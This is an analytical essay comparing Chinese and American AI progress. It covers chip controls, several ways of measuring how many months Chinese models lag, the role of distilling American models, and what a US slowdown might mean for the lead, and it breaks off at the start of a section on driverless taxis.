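China's emphasis on applications did not fade when the United States eased its chip controls. The State Council published AI Plus the month after Washington lifted the H20 restriction, and the manufacturing plan came out in the same month as the H200 rule. This timing is weak evidence that the chip shortage did not cause the emphasis, because officials draft such plans over many months and, after so many policy reversals, had good reason not to rely on American chips. Beijing's own limits on the H20 and H200 are stronger evidence, because they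 show that by 2026 part of the shortage was the government's choice, though it may have been protecting Chinese chipmakers rather than favouring applications. The state also kept investing in compute. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes a national computing project, begun around 2022, that aimed to expand the country's capacity by 2025.

Chinese companies seem to have had much less choice. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the problem was "bans on shipments of advanced chips" and never money. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips. In 2026 Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, normally used for gaming and design, for AI, which suggests that they still wanted more computing power.

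It seems likely that the Chinese government chose to emphasize applications and that the export controls gave it another reason to continue, while Chinese companies would train larger models if they could. Nobody is offering China enough of the newest chips to test this. Trump has suggested that the United States could sell China Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Beijing would then face much the same choice as it did with the H200.

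## How far apart the best models are

Epoch AI estimates that since 2023 the best Chinese models have been about seven months behind the best American ones on average, and American government tests of individual models give similar results. That is a small gap for a country with perhaps a seventh of America's computing power. Other sources give different figures, such as 2.7 percent, three points or two months, mostly because they measure different things.

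### How to count a lag in months

Epoch AI measures how far Chinese models lag behind American ones using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions and tasks) into one score. For each day, Epoch takes the highest score any Chinese model has reached and finds the last day on which the leading American model did no better. The lag is the time between the two days. Epoch treats scores within one point of each other as equal.

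On 16 December 2025, the highest Chinese score in Epoch's table was 145.3, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. OpenAI had passed that score on 16 April with o3, which scored 146.8, so China's lag was eight months. Since 2023 the lag has varied between 4 and 14 months. It was longest in spring 2024, because no Chinese model beat GPT-4, released in March 2023, until May 2024.

The lag grows by a day every day until a Chinese developer releases something better, and then it drops suddenly. A new American model, however good, usually doesn't change the lag on the day it comes out. Tiny differences in score can also move the lag by months. If Qwen3-Max had scored half a point higher, it would have counted as o3's equal. The count would then have started in July, when xAI released Grok 4, and the lag on 16 December would have been about five months. Epoch's margin of error for Qwen3-Max runs from 139.8 to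 153.2, so a half-point difference is well within it. The three-year average is much more reliable than the figure for any one day.

The gap in points is steadier. By Epoch's estimates, the frontier has been rising by 14 to 15 ECI points a year, so seven months corresponds to about 8 or 9 points. That fits the gap on 16 December, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro had 154.0, 8.7 points more than Qwen3-Max. In April 2026 the gap was 7.8 points, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 159.4 and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 151.6. Epoch compares a gap of 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months apart.

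### What the 2.7 percent gap means

Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, according to The Next Web. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings similar to chess ratings. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503 and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7 percent of the lower rating.

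A percentage difference between two ratings means very little, because the scale has no natural zero. Comparing ratings this way is like calling a day at 20 degrees Celsius twice as warm as a day at 10. Arena could add 1,000 points to every rating without changing the information the ratings contain.

| Change to every rating | American model | Chinese model | Gap in percent | How often voters prefer the American answer |
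|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,503 | 1,464 | 2.7% | 56% |
| Subtract 1,000 | 503 | 464 | 8.4% | 56% |
| Add 1,000 | 2,503 | 2,464 | 1.6% | 56% |

The last column comes from the standard formula for such ratings, 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the difference in points. A difference of 39 gives 0.56, which means voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56 times in 100, ignoring ties.

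The Next Web contrasts the 2.7 percent with a gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. But the older figures are differences in benchmark scores, so at least part of the apparent drop comes from a change in what was measured.

Even the 56 percent figure measures voters' preferences rather than the models' abilities. A request for a birthday toast, for example, reveals little about whether a model could also write an operating system. In the ratings for 9 to 15 November 2026, published in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was still sixth with 1,503 points, while its newer Opus 4.8 was 27th with 1,482. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,526, and the highest-rated Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had 1,487. The gap between them was again 39 points, although every leading developer had released new models since March.

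Arena separately ranks models on building web pages, where voters judge something closer to a finished product. Claude Fable 5.2 led Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, by 151 points in that ranking. By the same formula, voters would prefer Claude's page about 70% of the time.

### What government testers found

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, runs its own tests of Chinese models. In November 2025 CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but behind the leading American ones. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks and judged it about eight months behind the leading American models and roughly level with GPT-5. The table gives six of the nine results.

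| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Advanced school mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
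| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |

The models all answer nearly every question on the mathematics test correctly, so it can't show which is better. The wide gaps are in the last three rows. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private, and the ARC-AGI-2 tasks it used are also not public. Wide gaps on these two tests fit the suspicion that Chinese developers train towards public tests. But the gap is just as wide on the hacking challenges, which are public (CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from part of the set), so the difficulty of the tasks probably explains some of the pattern.

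CAISI combined the results using item response theory, a method that exam designers use to compare students. It gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score. A model has a 50 percent chance of solving a task when the two scores are equal, and every additional 400 points of ability multiplies its odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point difference makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times as good, so it would solve roughly 93 percent of tasks on which DeepSeek had an even chance. The 56 percent preference on Arena suggests a much smaller gap.

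Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, in overall ability and matched the newer Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached similar results for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. One has 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from those for technically minded beginners to those for people with more than ten years' experience. The other requires the model to break into simulated company networks step by step. AISI reports that leading open-weight models lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its tests of models from January to September 2025.

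| Chinese model | Tester | What the tester measured | Closest American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Overall ability | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Benchmarks DeepSeek chose | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Simulated network | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
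| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

AISI's headline range leaves out DeepSeek's result on the simulated network. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence, since they come from only a few networks and don't show whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or couldn't follow a long plan. AISI also didn't try to get the best performance out of the Chinese models, so it probably underestimates them slightly.

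AISI also cautions that its result doesn't predict what comes next. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen, and GLM-5.2 matches only models from before those jumps. A four-month lag would grow to ten months if the next Chinese models took another six months to catch up with Mythos.

The British and American governments jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, a week after its release, and again tested only its hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. In one of them, ExploitBench, a model has to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models, which the testers didn't name, averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well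 behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, running code of its own choosing, while the American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The other test was to break into a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps, and the best American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models finished it six and seven times. The network had no defenders, and setting off an alarm had no consequences for the model.

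UK AISI and CAISI call these results preliminary and don't convert them into a gap in months. They could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3. They also switched off the American models' safeguards, which members of the public can't do. That's the right way to measure the models' capabilities, but it overstates the gap for an ordinary criminal. Kimi K3's safeguards did nothing to stop the attacks, so a criminal might get more help from it than from the stronger American models.

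### The standings in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, which compares models and the companies that host them, publishes an Intelligence Index that many news stories cite. The October version combined ten tests, including tests of office work, programming and very hard exam questions. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points (Schock, 2026, *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle*). Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* puts Moonshot's October model fourth with 55. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 53 (송, 2026, *키미 K3.1 프로*).

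Kimi's three-point gap to the leader has probably grown since, but the published scores don't reliably show by how much. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 65 in November. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index so that developers couldn't train on most of it, around the time Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 5 November. Kimi's 55 comes from the old index and Claude's 65 almost certainly comes from the new one, so the ten-point difference between them isn't meaningful.

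Moonshot's own results show K3.1 Pro's strengths and weaknesses. The selection below comes from a longer table in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

| Benchmark | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work in a computer's command line) | 65.7 | 58.2 | 66.4 |
| Automation Bench-AA (automating business tasks) | 73.3 | 68.5 | 69.5 |
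| Program Bench (programming) | 31.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (scientific computing) | 38.1 | 68.1 | 63.3 |
| HLE-Diamond (very hard exam questions) | 39.4 | 65.8 | 60.9 |
| ExploitBench (hacking) | 74.7 | 100 | 91.0 |

K3.1 Pro is roughly level with the American models on office work and some programming, but far behind on hard science. A Chinese logistics company using it to process invoices might not notice the difference, but a research chemist probably would.

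The hacking score is close to the 76.2 percent that the top American models averaged in the government test in July. If the two tests are comparable, Moonshot had caught up with July's American models by late October. But Moonshot ran its own test, and the method affects scores a good deal. Even the government testers have published two scores for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, 21 percent and, two weeks later, 24 percent.

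The Chinese models compare better on price than on scores, though they aren't always cheaper. AISI estimated that a full attempt at its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at list prices. 송 reports that K3.1 Pro costs about a third as much per task as Claude Opus 5.5 but is slow and long-winded. In July, however, Kimi K3 cost more than Claude Opus 4.8 in a test of office work and took nearly an hour per task.

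### Why the sources disagree

Developers sometimes train their models towards the benchmarks that customers and journalists look at, which raises scores by more than it raises ability. DeepSeek's report on V4 Pro implies a lag of two months, while CAISI's tests, which used different benchmarks, imply eight. Epoch AI says open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers train more towards the public ones.

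Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) provides one good piece of evidence on the other side. It describes a private test of office work, in which models get thousands of files and have to produce spreadsheets and presentations. Kimi K3 came second with 1,543 points, behind Claude Fable 5 with 1,574 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 1,501. Because the test is private, Moonshot couldn't have trained on its questions. Two days later, the American and British testers published their hacking results, in which Kimi K3 did less than half as well as its American rivals. The choice of task probably matters more here than whether the test is public.

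Index-makers also change their tests. Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026, but by October Schock was giving its score as 44, because Artificial Analysis had changed the index. Comparing Kimi K3's July score with Claude Opus 5.5's October score of 58 would suggest a gap of one point, when the gap on the October index was 14 points. Epoch's scores also shift when it adds new data, though by less. GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 in one edition and 153.7 in a later one.

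Every lag in months is calculated from release dates, so it leaves out models that developers have built but not released to the public. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and tests its safety for five months before releasing it in June. A Chinese company reaches the same level in September and releases its model at once. The lag between releases is three months, but the Chinese company was eight months behind. Epoch AI lists unreleased American models as a reason its estimates may be too low. American developers also release some models to only a few customers. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to security customers it has approved. Chinese companies may hold models back too, but they have less reason to wait when they are trying to catch up.

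DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai also have a stake in the results of their tests, because they sell access to their models. Z.ai, now a listed company, claimed that GLM-5.2's programming ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Developers do sometimes publish results that favor a competitor. Eight rows in Moonshot's table are internal tests, and GPT-6 Astra beats K3.1 Pro on several of them.

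CAISI belongs to the government department that writes the chip export controls, so a finding that Chinese models are well behind suits that department. But CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, ran the Chinese models with their developers' recommended settings, and reproduced some of the developers' scores to check for errors. For GLM-5.2, it used a special prompt from Z.ai, without which the mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. AISI's separate tests of GLM-5.2's hacking ability agree with CAISI's. I would trust CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro is eight months behind much more than DeepSeek's estimate of two months, though eight is perhaps the upper end of a range.

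By late November, some observers expected the gap to widen. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could be up to nine months.

### The gap between open and closed models

Many reports treat the gap between open-weight and closed models as the gap between China and the United States. The two gaps are similar because almost all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months is for the gap between open and closed models, but both of the recent open models it tested are Chinese.

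Epoch AI's estimates of the gaps for open models and Chinese models are closer than they look, because it used a more generous rule for open models. It found that the best open models were four months behind on average from January to late May 2026, compared with seven months for Chinese models since 2023. It counted an open model as having caught up if, given the uncertainty in the scores, it had at least a 5 percent chance of being better than the older closed model. When Epoch required a higher score instead, the lag rose from four months to six. The gap in points was 8, about the same as for Chinese models.

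The two gaps can also move in opposite directions. While the gap between the countries was shrinking on Arena, the best closed model's lead over the best open one grew from 0.5 percent in August 2024 to 3.3 percent in March 2026, The Next Web reports. Those percentages have the same problem as the 2.7 percent figure, but the direction is probably right because they come from one scale. The best open model was also further behind than the best Chinese one, so the best Chinese model on Arena at the time, ByteDance's, was closed.

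Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October but did not publish its weights until 5 November. For nearly two weeks it was a closed model, so it narrowed the gap between China and the United States but did not change the gap between open and closed models.

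## How much of China's progress depends on American models

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by an average of seven months. That is a short lag for developers with perhaps a sixteenth of the leading American laboratories' computing power. One reason for it is that they can learn from American models. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants tighter export controls, estimates that Chinese models would be about 13 months behind if their developers couldn't train on the outputs of American ones. The estimate is based on little data, but it matters because if Chinese developers need American models to learn from, the United States could slow its own development with less risk of losing the lead.

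### What a follower gains

A late 2026 ChinaTalk analysis compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader, who faces the wind. It calls all the benefits of this position "drafting".

One benefit of following American laboratories is knowing which methods work. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason through a problem before answering, several other laboratories built reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). They could commit to the method because OpenAI had shown that it worked. Published research, gossip and researchers who change jobs spread the details.

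Laboratories that wait also pay less for training material. Frontier laboratories pay a premium for new datasets and for reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks that a computer can mark, such as fixing a broken program so that it passes a set of tests. According to ChinaTalk, the sellers often offer the same material more widely some months later, at a much lower price.

Epoch AI points out that even a laboratory that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a new model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu also use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so following American laboratories hasn't spared them most of the cost of research. American laboratories can also copy Chinese methods, especially when the Chinese models are open.

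Some Chinese labs also follow other Chinese labs. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports unverified claims from insiders that Moonshot and Zhipu built recent models on DeepSeek's open designs. One person described months of experiments that did worse than waiting for DeepSeek's next release.

### Distillation

Distillation is the benefit that gets the most attention. Toner (2026) described it to a US Senate committee as prompting one model for outputs that a developer can use to train another. A company that wants its model to repair faulty software could let the model try thousands of repairs and learn from the few that succeed, which is reinforcement learning and takes a great deal of compute. Or it could have a stronger model do the repairs and train its own model to imitate them. American laboratories put much of their compute into this kind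 of reinforcement learning, and a company that distils their models gets part of the result without paying for that compute.

Distillation is also an ordinary technique that developers use to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says most of it is harmless processing of existing data. The dispute is about training a competing product on another company's model, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic forbid in their terms of service. Toner describes this as a breach of contract. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, went further in an April 2026 memo, where he treated large-scale distillation by foreign actors as the theft of American research but accepted the technique itself as legitimate (The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*).

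In February 2026 Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. By September it was reporting more than 180 million messages to five Chinese firms in five months, 151 million of them to Alibaba. These figures rest on Anthropic's own judgements about which customers were distilling its models, although OpenAI and Google have described similar campaigns.

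The number of messages doesn't show how much the Chinese models improved. The clearest public evidence comes from DeepSeek, which used its own R1 model to teach smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Epoch AI reported the scores below. Active parameters are those a model uses to process each piece of text.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (mathematics problems) | GPQA Diamond (graduate science) |
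|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Largest student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Medium student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of its teacher's score on MATH but less than half of it on the science questions. Epoch AI found that distillation had the same effect as multiplying pre-training compute several-fold on the science test and by hundreds or more on MATH. It guesses, with low confidence, that the gain is several-fold across a broad range of tasks. It doubts that this would make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, partly because developers still have to do their own large-scale reinforcement learning to get a good reasoning model.

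### From 16 times the compute to 13 months

IFP's estimate, as ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* report it, has four steps:

1. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad.
2. Going by how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months.
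3. Going by evidence such as the R1 experiments, distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months.
4. That leaves a lead of about 6.5 months, which is close to the measured one.

Sixteen is four doublings, so if every doubling is worth the same amount of time, each is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. Distillation then gives China the equivalent of two doublings or, as 80,000 Hours puts it, four times as many chips. By the same arithmetic, the American laboratories would lose about 3.25 months of their lead if they gave up half their compute.

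This estimate assumes that each doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, and other estimates differ. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of about one to two years. At IFP's rate, the lead would be 11 months.

Calculating the gap from compute also assumes that both sides have equally good methods. Chip sales have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate a sixteenfold increase takes three years. If the American frontier advances by the same amount in 13 months, much of the advance must come from better methods and data. Chinese developers get some of these by following American research. If China were completely cut off from that research, it might therefore be more than 13 months behind.

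ChinaTalk's adjustments support the same conclusion. It adds about two months to the measured lag because American companies hold finished models back for longer, and it suspects that drafting as a whole saves Chinese developers more than 6.5 months. With both adjustments, the lag without drafting would be more than 15 months. IFP's estimate based on compute alone is 13 months, so either compute matters more than IFP thinks or the American laboratories have other advantages, such as better-paid researchers.

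The figure for distillation is the weakest part. In the R1 experiments, DeepSeek had full access to the teacher's reasoning, the students were no bigger than the teacher, and the tests were mostly mathematics and science. A Chinese company that distils Claude is trying to improve a very large model at many kinds of work and sees much less of the reasoning. Epoch AI's "several-fold" estimate agrees with IFP's fourfold estimate, but Epoch AI relied partly on the same experiments. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, cited in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. He starts from a gap of three to six months, so it would grow to somewhat under a year at most.

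I'd treat 13 months as a reasonable middle guess, with anything from 9 to 18 months easy to believe.

### What Chinese developers do for themselves

The Chinese government has publicly rejected the accusations of distillation and threatened countermeasures if Washington uses them to contain Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Ahmed reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress comes from distillation. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) instead defends distillation as a "widely accepted industry technique" that Americans have turned into a political issue. Fudan has a point about how common it is, since Tom's Hardware cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used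 outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to make early training data.

China's better argument is its work on efficiency. DeepSeek invented a way to cut the memory a model needs while it answers (multi-head latent attention) and a method of reinforcement learning that needs less compute (GRPO). Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth of the compute it guesses was used to train OpenAI's o1. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, which is otherwise about China's dependence on American ideas, says Chinese laboratories lead the world in research on efficient models. Graylin told DW that American chip curbs had forced Chinese laboratories to be "more creative and efficient".

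These inventions are original, but they explain less of the short lag than they seem to. DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American laboratories can use them too, and a method that doubles everyone's efficiency doesn't narrow a sixteenfold gap. Developing new methods also requires experiments, which take compute. Epoch AI notes that the transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI, and it sees no reason to expect laboratories with little compute to innovate faster. R1's low cost is also partly due to OpenAI having already shown that reasoning models worked.

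Talent is another Chinese strength. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, by one count of conference papers. But many of them work in the United States. Qian reports that of 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

The June 2026 essay *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* accepts that a frontier model's outputs give a new model a very good start in reasoning, but denies that they are the main driver of Chinese progress or that losing them would slow it much. In his testimony to Congress, Chan takes a milder position, calling the campaigns serious but saying they don't fully explain how Chinese laboratories built world-class models.

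At the other extreme, the America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American models because each Chinese model follows a round of distillation. The steady lag is poor evidence for this, because a steady gap in compute would produce the same pattern without any copying. Epoch AI thinks the gap in capabilities has stayed about the same because the gap in compute has.

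ByteDance may provide better evidence than any of these arguments. In July 2026 its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff not to distil other companies' models. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that distillation would at best let ByteDance keep closing the gap, and that it would be difficult to surpass the frontier that way. He also acknowledged that the decision was making ByteDance fall behind, which he had little reason to say if distillation were worthless. The Information reported another motive for the ban, that ByteDance wanted to avoid trouble with the White House, but this doesn't affect the admission. ByteDance earns enough from other products to afford to sell weaker models for a while, but Moonshot probably doesn't.

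### Anthropic's one to two years

Anthropic claims in *2028* (2026) that the United States and its allies may be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" if they restrict Chinese access to American chips and curb distillation. The company wants tighter rules on smuggling, foreign data centres and chipmaking equipment, and a law that makes distillation attacks clearly illegal.

Anthropic has an interest in this because it sells the models that Chinese companies copy and competes with the cheaper products they make. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) notes that Anthropic's paper came out during President Trump's trip to China in May. Sokhansanj thinks policymakers should ask how much distillation contributes to China's progress before they lock in new restrictions.

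The lower end of Anthropic's range is close to IFP's 13 months, but the upper end is much harder to reach from compute alone. Anthropic cites a study which found that with stronger restrictions America would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. At 3.25 months per doubling, that is a lead of about 11 months. A 24-month lead would require nearly 170 times as much compute. Anthropic's argument for a longer lead is that AI will increasingly do AI research, so whoever has more chips and better models will also improve their models faster. That may turn out to be true, but IFP's figures can't confirm it because they come from past progress.

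American companies have already made distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for customers who are trying to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. Hindustan Times reports that the measures might cost Anthropic 5 to 7 percent of its revenue.

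Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax might have collected 100 billion tokens (pieces of text a little shorter than a word) from Claude, while distilling R1 took around 4 billion. A 90 percent cut would still leave MiniMax with 10 billion, more than twice the amount used for R1. A 99 percent cut would leave 1 billion, about a quarter of the R1 amount. Each token would also be less useful without the reasoning behind it. ChinaTalk explains that programming is the hardest skill to protect because customers have to see the code a model writes and the actions it takes, and Chinese developers can check that code by running it.

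If distillation matters as much as IFP thinks, Chinese models should now fall further behind. Ahmed's figure of a lag of up to nine months would be consistent with that, and DeepSeek was reportedly struggling with the new defences against distillation in November. But Washington also tightened its rules on renting chips abroad that month, and Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips. If the lag does grow, it will be hard to tell whether the defences or the chip rules caused it.

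### If American developers slowed down

In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei argued that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because otherwise Chinese projects that hadn't slowed would pull ahead. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, argued against slowing at all, saying the United States was only six to nine months ahead and "every month counts".

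tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, object that today's lag isn't the right budget. They want to know what the gap would become if America slowed, and that depends on how much of China's capability is homegrown and how much comes from American models, chips and research. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, makes a related distinction between how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, which people can measure, and how long the follower will take to reach the leader, which they have to forecast.

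IFP's numbers give a rough forecast of what would happen if every American laboratory stopped improving its models. If Chinese developers needed no help, they would catch up in seven months. If they depend on distilling American models, copying could bring them closer to the American level but not past it. They would pass it only when their own compute would have been enough to reach it without copying, after about 13 months.

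The table extends this to a partial slowdown. The number of months is the lead divided by the share of its normal speed that America gives up.

| American pace | Months until China overtakes, with no dependence (7 months behind) | Months until China overtakes, if it has to pass unaided (13 months behind) |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 7 | 13 |
| Half speed | 14 | 26 |
| Three-quarters speed | 28 | 52 |

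Both columns assume that Chinese developers would otherwise keep improving as fast as the American frontier does today. If they get some of that speed from new American methods, they would slow down too and take longer.

ChinaTalk considers two more realistic policies and concludes that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the lead than many people think. In one, the government limits the resources American laboratories can use, such as compute. ChinaTalk expects this to take away a chunk of the lead, but probably not all of it. The result depends on the size of the cut and on how distillation works. Distillation may always let Chinese laboratories close half of the lead that compute produces, or it may let them close a fixed 6.5 months, up to the point where they have no better model to copy.

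| American compute | Advantage over China | Lead from compute alone | Lead if distillation recovers half | Lead if distillation is worth 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 to 1 | 9.75 months | 4.9 months | 3.25 months |
| A quarter | 4 to 1 | 6.5 months | 3.25 months | None |

On either assumption, it seems the United States could halve its compute and still keep a lead, but cutting compute to a quarter might eliminate that lead. Most actual safety proposals would have a far smaller effect. Astral Codex Ten estimates that they would affect the race by perhaps 1 to 2 percent, and a laboratory that gave up 2 percent of its compute would lose about three days at IFP's rate.

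The other policy ChinaTalk discusses would let laboratories keep building but require them to test new models for longer before release. Suppose American companies now hold models for two months, a rule raises that to eight, and Chinese developers are nine months behind the unreleased models. If the Chinese developers don't depend on American releases at all, they stay nine months behind, but the gap customers see shrinks from seven months to one. If they depend entirely on those releases, everything they learn arrives six months later, so the true gap with the unreleased models grows to 15 months and customers still see a gap of seven. ChinaTalk expects the true gap to stay the same or widen.

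The June essay on distillation is the most serious challenge to this reasoning. If Chinese laboratories would barely slow down without the outputs of American models, as the essay argues, the seven-month column is more accurate and Amodei's budget is as small as it looks. ByteDance's experience is evidence against the essay. The size of the distillation campaigns is too, since companies rarely put that much effort into something of little use, but neither shows that the benefit is as large as six months.

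Another weakness of these calculations is that they hold China's speed constant. Under one proposal to restrict the use of AI to automate AI research, Chinese laboratories that ignored the limit could speed up while American ones slowed down. They would have the main tool once they had copied a good enough programming model. Researchers at Chinese laboratories doubt that it would be so easy. They told Hindustan Times that AI that builds its own successors may need sophisticated infrastructure that companies relying on distillation won't have.

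A slowdown that went on for enough years would also outlast China's current chip shortage. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years but is much less sure about what follows, when China may make more of its own chips. Slowing to half speed for a year is therefore less risky in 2027 than in the early 2030s.

Qian doubts that a better estimate would settle the matter in Washington. Several people told her on a recent trip there that the United States should get further ahead so that it could slow down more comfortably. She asked how far ahead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

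## Self-driving vehicles on the road

China doesn't seem to be well ahead of America in driverless taxis, even though its AI strategy puts more emphasis on applications. The busiest robotaxi service with published figures is Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet therefore both builds the Gemini models and runs thousands of driverless cars. China's emphasis on applications is easier to see in private cars, where driver assistance has spread to the cheapest cars on sale.

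### Driverless taxis

The companies report very different things, so their figures are hard to put in one table. A dash means the sources below give no figure.

| Company | Vehicles | Places | Rides | Distance | What the company or regulator counts |
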